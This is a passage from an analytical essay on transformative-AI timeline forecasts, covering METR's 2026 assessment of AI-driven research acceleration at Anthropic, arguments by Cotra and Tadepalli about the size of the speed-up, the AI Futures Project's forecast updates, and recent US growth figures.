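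Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He gave at least a 10% chance by 2036, and said he would have trouble understanding anyone who went below 10% or above 50% for that date. The lower bound has held up well as a reason not to dismiss early dates. The upper bound looks much worse in late 2026, when many forecasters expect transformative AI well before 2036. Karnofsky had described one way it could arrive early, in which profitable products might attract investment, leading to better algorithms and cheaper computing, and then to more products.

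He was less accurate about the order of events. His best guess was that narrow systems, such as translation and voice recognition, would gradually take on broader work. Instead, developers built generic language models early and then trained them for particular kinds of work, which is closer to the short-horizon hypothesis.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Cotra's 2022 version of the forecast predicted that models trained mostly on short tasks would speed up AI research before they transformed anything else. The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

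METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

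METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable analyses of the data, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR says the lower figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise no change in pace.

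*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain it. A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause, and other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

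Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how far they depended on the missing material. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration and, to a somewhat lesser extent, about how large it was.

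Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reported that its staff and other contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the new code is as useful as the old, a standard economic formula implies that each person does √8, or about 2.8, times as much research work in total. This is weaker evidence than finished models, because the amount of code can also grow when code is longer or less useful.

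Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. She took no part in METR's assessment and hasn't seen the removed evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute. If computing grows at its old pace, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She allows for a range of 2 to 3.
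2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must work at the square of that rate, or 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes a growing speed-up. Cotra puts the current one at about 10.

Anthropic employees informally report about a 12-fold speed-up from internal models. This is close to Cotra's figure, but people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. Her second step also assumes that labour can replace computing fairly easily. If the elasticity is 0.7, the value Epoch AI took from American manufacturing, it would take roughly 5 to 26 times as much labour to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast.

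Computing for experiments may explain more of the acceleration than METR allows. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it will buy more computing to test their extra ideas. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. The formula Tadepalli uses weights labour at 0.55 and experiment computing at 0.45. If both grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's direct share below half. On this view, AI still set off the acceleration but couldn't have produced all of it without a large increase in computing.

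Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI making progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier report, considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already reached the company's early warning threshold. Cotra notes that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

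### Forecasts after the acceleration

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, changed its forecasts several times in 2026. It forecasts an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In April, the project moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, after models completed longer programming tasks than he expected.

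By August, the group preferred to forecast from how much AI speeds programmers up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate the extra speed, which is the speed-up minus one. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was 2, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would arrive when the speed-up reached 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and again gives a date around the middle of 2028. The group judged that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

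METR's assessment changed this within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company would prefer these systems alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI, which is a higher bar than the Automated Coder. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

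Such large changes in three months partly reflect how heavily these forecasts depend on a few estimates. If Cotra's tenfold speed-up applied to programming, for example, Kokotajlo's August formula would leave only about one doubling, or five months. With the 2.8-fold speed-up implied by Anthropic's code figures, it would leave more than three doublings, or about 17 months. Forecasters had also disagreed widely beforehand. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5.

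So far, events have followed the order Cotra described in 2022, with AI research speeding up before most other work. It is less clear that they fit the short-horizon hypothesis, because Anthropic hasn't published how long its models' training tasks were. METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks, where quick feedback is easiest to get. A twofold acceleration is still far from the tenfold one in Cotra's example.

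### Tenfold economic growth

Cotra's threshold for transformative AI is a world economy that doubles every two and a half years, which requires growth of about 32% a year. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate. At that rate, it would double in 16 to 17 years.

Growth of 4.3% is fast for a rich country, but it is only about one and a half times the baseline in Cotra's definition, a doubling every 25 years, or 2.8% a year. One quarter is also too short to show a lasting change. Consumer spending and business investment in AI both contributed, and building data centres adds to GDP before the models inside them do any useful work. If AI were already replacing a large share of labour, output per hour should be rising unusually fast, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it only 2.1% above the previous year,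 a rate near the bottom of its range over the past two years.

These figures show that transformative AI is not yet in wide use, but a company may have trained such a model already or may do so soon. Cotra's forecast was for when a project could afford the training run. Wide use would come later, because factories, laboratories and regulators would take time to respond even to a model that could do all of the work.
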